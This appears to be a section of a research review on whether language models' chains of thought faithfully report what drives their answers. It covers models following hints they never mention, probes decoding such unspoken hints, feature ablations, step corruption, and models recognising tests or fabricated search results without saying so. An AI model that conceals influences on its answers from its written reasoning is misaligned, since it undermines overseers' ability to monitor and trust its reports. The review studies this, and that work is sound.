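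*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned arithmetic by reinforcement learning with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed wrong hints but mentioned them rarely and inconsistently. Each of four changes to the training procedure made it mention hints much more often.

The researchers then tested whether these mentions affected the answer. They changed the hint's value either in the prompt or in the reasoning text, and measured how much each change affected the answer. After the modified training, the answer depended more on the value in the text. The hint now influenced the answer through what the model wrote, so the model had learned more than to add a sentence about the hint.

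### Hints that remain in the activations

A model might leave out a hint because it no longer represents the hint by the time it writes its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that the earlier behavioural studies didn't examine internal representations, so they couldn't test this.

Later studies suggest that the information often remains. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trained probes on the residual stream at the last token of the reasoning. The probes could recover which option the hint had suggested even when the reasoning never mentioned it. In one Qwen model, the hinted option was easier to decode near the beginning and end of the reasoning than in the middle, which the paper interprets as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer.

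*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes related work on predicting whether a model would use a hint. Probes of the model's activations predicted this as accurately as another language model that read the full reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning were more accurate. So the activations can contain evidence of a hint's influence that a reader of the text would miss.

These results are evidence that a model can still represent a hint it doesn't mention. They are weaker evidence of how strong that representation is, because a probe can decode a weak signal accurately if there is little noise. The persistence is also hard to interpret, because the hint is still in the prompt and attention can retrieve it at any point. A model could lose the representation midway through its reasoning and rebuild it at the end.

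*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. The paper reports internal traces of hint-related words at the start of the reasoning, near the word "answer", and at changes of direction such as "however". It suggests that a hint stating the answer encourages the model to justify that answer afterward, whereas a subtler hint can shape the reasoning the model uses to reach its answer. In that case, the written steps do cause the answer, but the account is incomplete because it leaves out the hint.

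### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

Hint experiments test only the influences that researchers plant. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary features that a model uses both when it answers immediately and when it reasons first.

They ran each question twice, once directly, without reasoning, and once with the model's own reasoning text before the answer, and kept only the questions where the two answers agreed. They then used the same sparse autoencoder to split the activation at the answer position in each run into features. On average, the features active in both runs made up between a third and three quarters of those active in the direct run, depending on the model and dataset.

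The researchers then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell:

Δ*p* = P(answer | *r*) − P(answer | *r* without the shared features)

Here *r* is the residual stream at the answer position. They also measured overlap between the two runs in three ways, including the cosine similarity between the runs' lists of feature activations. Each cell of the table gives Δ*p* averaged over layers, followed in brackets by the rank correlation between cosine similarity and Δ*p*. This correlation would be 1 if higher similarity always came with a larger drop.

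| Model | LogiQA (logic) | OpenbookQA (science) | ARC-Easy (science) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.145 (0.04) | 0.275 (0.09) | 0.371 (0.10) | 0.037 (0.04) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.512 (0.14) | 0.589 (0.17) | 0.795 (0.11) | 0.160 (0.03) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.642 (0.07) | 0.798 (0.12) | 0.924 (0.08) | 0.169 (0.01) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.197 (0.14) | 0.282 (0.10) | 0.479 (0.14) | 0.124 (0.13) |
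| Gemma 2 9B | 0.356 (0.09) | 0.597 (0.21) | 0.810 (0.22) | 0.123 (0.09) |

Removing the shared features often had a large effect, but the amount of overlap only weakly predicted the size of that effect. The other two overlap measures were no better predictors. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median drop 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The low values for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, may be partly due to how Δ*p* is defined. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so Δ*p* has to be small if the model gives its answer a low probability when it can't reason first.

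To check that the effect was specific to the shared features, Wang and colleagues removed equal numbers of random features that were active only in the direct run. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, removing the random features lowered the answer's probability by 0.178, compared with 0.924 for the shared features. The difference was smaller in Llama, where the random features lowered it by 0.195 and the shared ones by 0.371.

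The researchers also removed the same number of features chosen for being the most active in the direct run. The effect was usually about the same as removing the shared features. On LogiQA, for example, the drop for Qwen3-8B was 0.678 with the most active features removed and 0.642 with the shared features removed. They conclude that reuse matters about as much as activation size. However, the two sets may contain largely the same features, in which case this comparison can't separate the effect of reuse from that of activation size.

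Using Δ*p* to judge the reasoning text is also a problem because both runs contain the same question and end in the same answer, so they would share many features even if the reasoning were irrelevant. The researchers found that features for the bare answer letters contributed almost nothing, but features for the content of the question or the chosen option could still contribute. A useful control would replace the reasoning with unrelated text that ends in the same answer. If the shared features and Δ*p* barely changed, we could learn little about the reasoning from this measure.

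### Important features that the text leaves out

Wang and colleagues also compared features with the text of the reasoning. For one question about the decline of Chinese folk art, Gemma 2 9B reasoned that the art was in crisis and needed protection. Some of the shared features matched this content, including one for academic terms about cultural heritage. Others responded to Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet or to exam questions translated from Chinese.

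Features in layers with a large Δ*p* didn't always correspond to anything in the text, and some things mentioned in the text didn't appear among the most active features.

A good explanation of the answer wouldn't normally mention that the question looks like a translated exam. A feature that represents this resemblance may help the model produce an answer in the right form without being a reason for choosing that answer. A test of whether the reasoning leaves out important information therefore has to separate features that favour one option over another from features that help the model answer at all. Checking whether an ablation lowers the probability of the chosen answer doesn't separate them, because ablating either kind of feature can lower it.

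The comparison with the text also relies on case studies. These show that a causally important feature can go unmentioned, but they don't show how often this happens or whether more active features are mentioned more often.

### Corrupting one step at a time

Researchers can test the text more directly by changing it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their measure, normalized logit difference decay (NLDD), starts from the margin by which the correct answer's score exceeds that of the best wrong answer:

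NLDD = 100 × (original margin − margin after corruption) / |original margin|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model became more confident in the right answer after the damage. The researchers first divide both margins by the typical spread of the model's scores, but this constant cancels out in the formula.

They tested three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. On grade-school maths, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder both scored above 96, so a corrupted step removed nearly all of their advantage for the right answer. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, the results diverged:

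| Model | Mean NLDD on PrOntoQA |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −52.5 |

Gemma answered 99% of these problems correctly but became more confident when its reasoning was damaged. Ye and colleagues conclude that it didn't rely on the reasoning and was justifying an answer it already had. But each corruption also shortened the text, so Gemma may have done better because it had less to read. Deleting the later steps without introducing an error would help distinguish between these explanations.

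Corrupting a step had the largest effect between 70% and 85% of the way through the reasoning. The researchers call this peak the reasoning horizon. Later steps had little effect on the answer or made the model less confident in it. On the maths problems, the peak came at step 5 of 6.

The term suggests a longer stretch of idle text than that example contains, since only one step follows the peak. Later steps score lower than the peak by definition. The sharpness of the fall is more informative, and a second method based on the steepest fall put the horizon within one step of the peak. We would also expect a late drop if the last step usually restates a result that the model has already written.

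Corrupting a written step can show that the answer depends on it, but not that the step accurately describes the state that produced it. A model could guess a number, present it as the result of a calculation, and then use it to reach the answer. The step would get a high NLDD even though the model never did the calculation.

Ye and colleagues also found information that a model represented but failed to use. In a task about nested brackets, a probe could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma got every problem wrong when it wrote out its reasoning.

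### Written steps and the J-space

If written steps carry intermediate results, a model should depend less on holding those results internally. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by ablating the J-space while a model solved grade-school maths problems. Ablation reduced performance less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered the same problems directly.

This supports the idea that text can perform some of the J-space's functions. The model still has to represent each result internally before writing it down, but it doesn't have to keep the result available for as long. Written reasoning may also break a problem into steps easy enough to do without the J-space, which would produce the same advantage.

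A representation that lasts only long enough to produce one word can still affect what the model writes later, because the word remains in the text. Short-lived information could therefore appear in a chain of thought even if the model couldn't retrieve it for a report several sentences later.

### Spoken and silent recognition

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated test-related concepts from the J-space, the share of responses containing such statements fell from 71% to 3%. The statements therefore depended causally on those internal concepts, which is necessary for a faithful report.

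The drop alone doesn't show what the ablation removed. Removing the J-lens vectors for these words could stop a model from writing about a test even if it still represented the situation as a test in some other form.

In another case, a model recognised that some search results were fabricated but didn't say so. A model can therefore represent a concept without writing about it. The two cases involve different situations, so comparing them can't show whether the unspoken recognition was weaker. The model might have represented the fabrication just as strongly but had no reason to mention it while working on its reply.

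### Whether strength predicts mention

In a simple version of the strength account, suppose a hint changes the answer when its internal strength exceeds 1 and appears in the reasoning when that strength exceeds 2. Suppose also that strength varies between questions, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average strength | Follows the hint | Mentions the hint | Unmentioned, as a share of hints followed |
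|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% | 86% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% | 68% |
| 2 | 84% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 14% |

Dhoot and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often models followed hints and what share of those hints they concealed. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed a middling share, while GPT-5.5 concealed the largest share but followed only a moderate number. If models differed only in how strongly they represented hints, those that followed more hints would conceal a smaller share.

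This is evidence against a single threshold for all models, but not against an effect of representation strength within one model. Training could give models different thresholds, and a sample of 11 models could miss a moderate correlation. How often a model follows a hint is also an indirect measure of how strongly it represents the hint, because a model can represent a hint strongly and still not follow it.

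The other evidence doesn't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues measured how much features affected the answer, but compared those features with the text only in examples. The probe studies tested whether a hint could be decoded, but didn't measure how active its representation was. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the statements depended on test-related concepts by ablating them, but removing a concept doesn't show whether a somewhat stronger one would appear in the text more often.

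A direct test would keep the question and hint fixed and strengthen the hint's internal representation in small steps while the model reasons. Researchers would record whether the answer changed and whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint as an influence. They would need to repeat the test with a direction that makes the hint's words more likely but carries no information about the hint, because the model could repeat those words without acknowledging the hint's influence.

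The same experiment could test the other two properties. Researchers could offer two hints with similar meanings to see whether the model names the wrong one, or restrict the strengthened representation to a few positions to see how long it has to last. If strengthening the representation made the model mention the hint more often only when the problem required it to write the information down, the demands of the task would matter more than a fixed threshold. If the model rarely mentioned the hint at any strength that left the text coherent, even as its answers followed the hint more often, something other than weakness would have to be preventing the mention, such as the representation's format or a habit learned in training.

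---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* I did not use S9, the paper by Gurnee and colleagues. According to my notes from earlier sections, a tool marked it "not to be used" at any address, and nothing in the new material lifts that restriction. The three findings attributed to Gurnee and colleagues here come from your brief, so they have no source marker and lack design details, the results on other tasks, and the follow-up on how the test-concept ablation changed behaviour. I can add these if you confirm that the paper is cleared for use.
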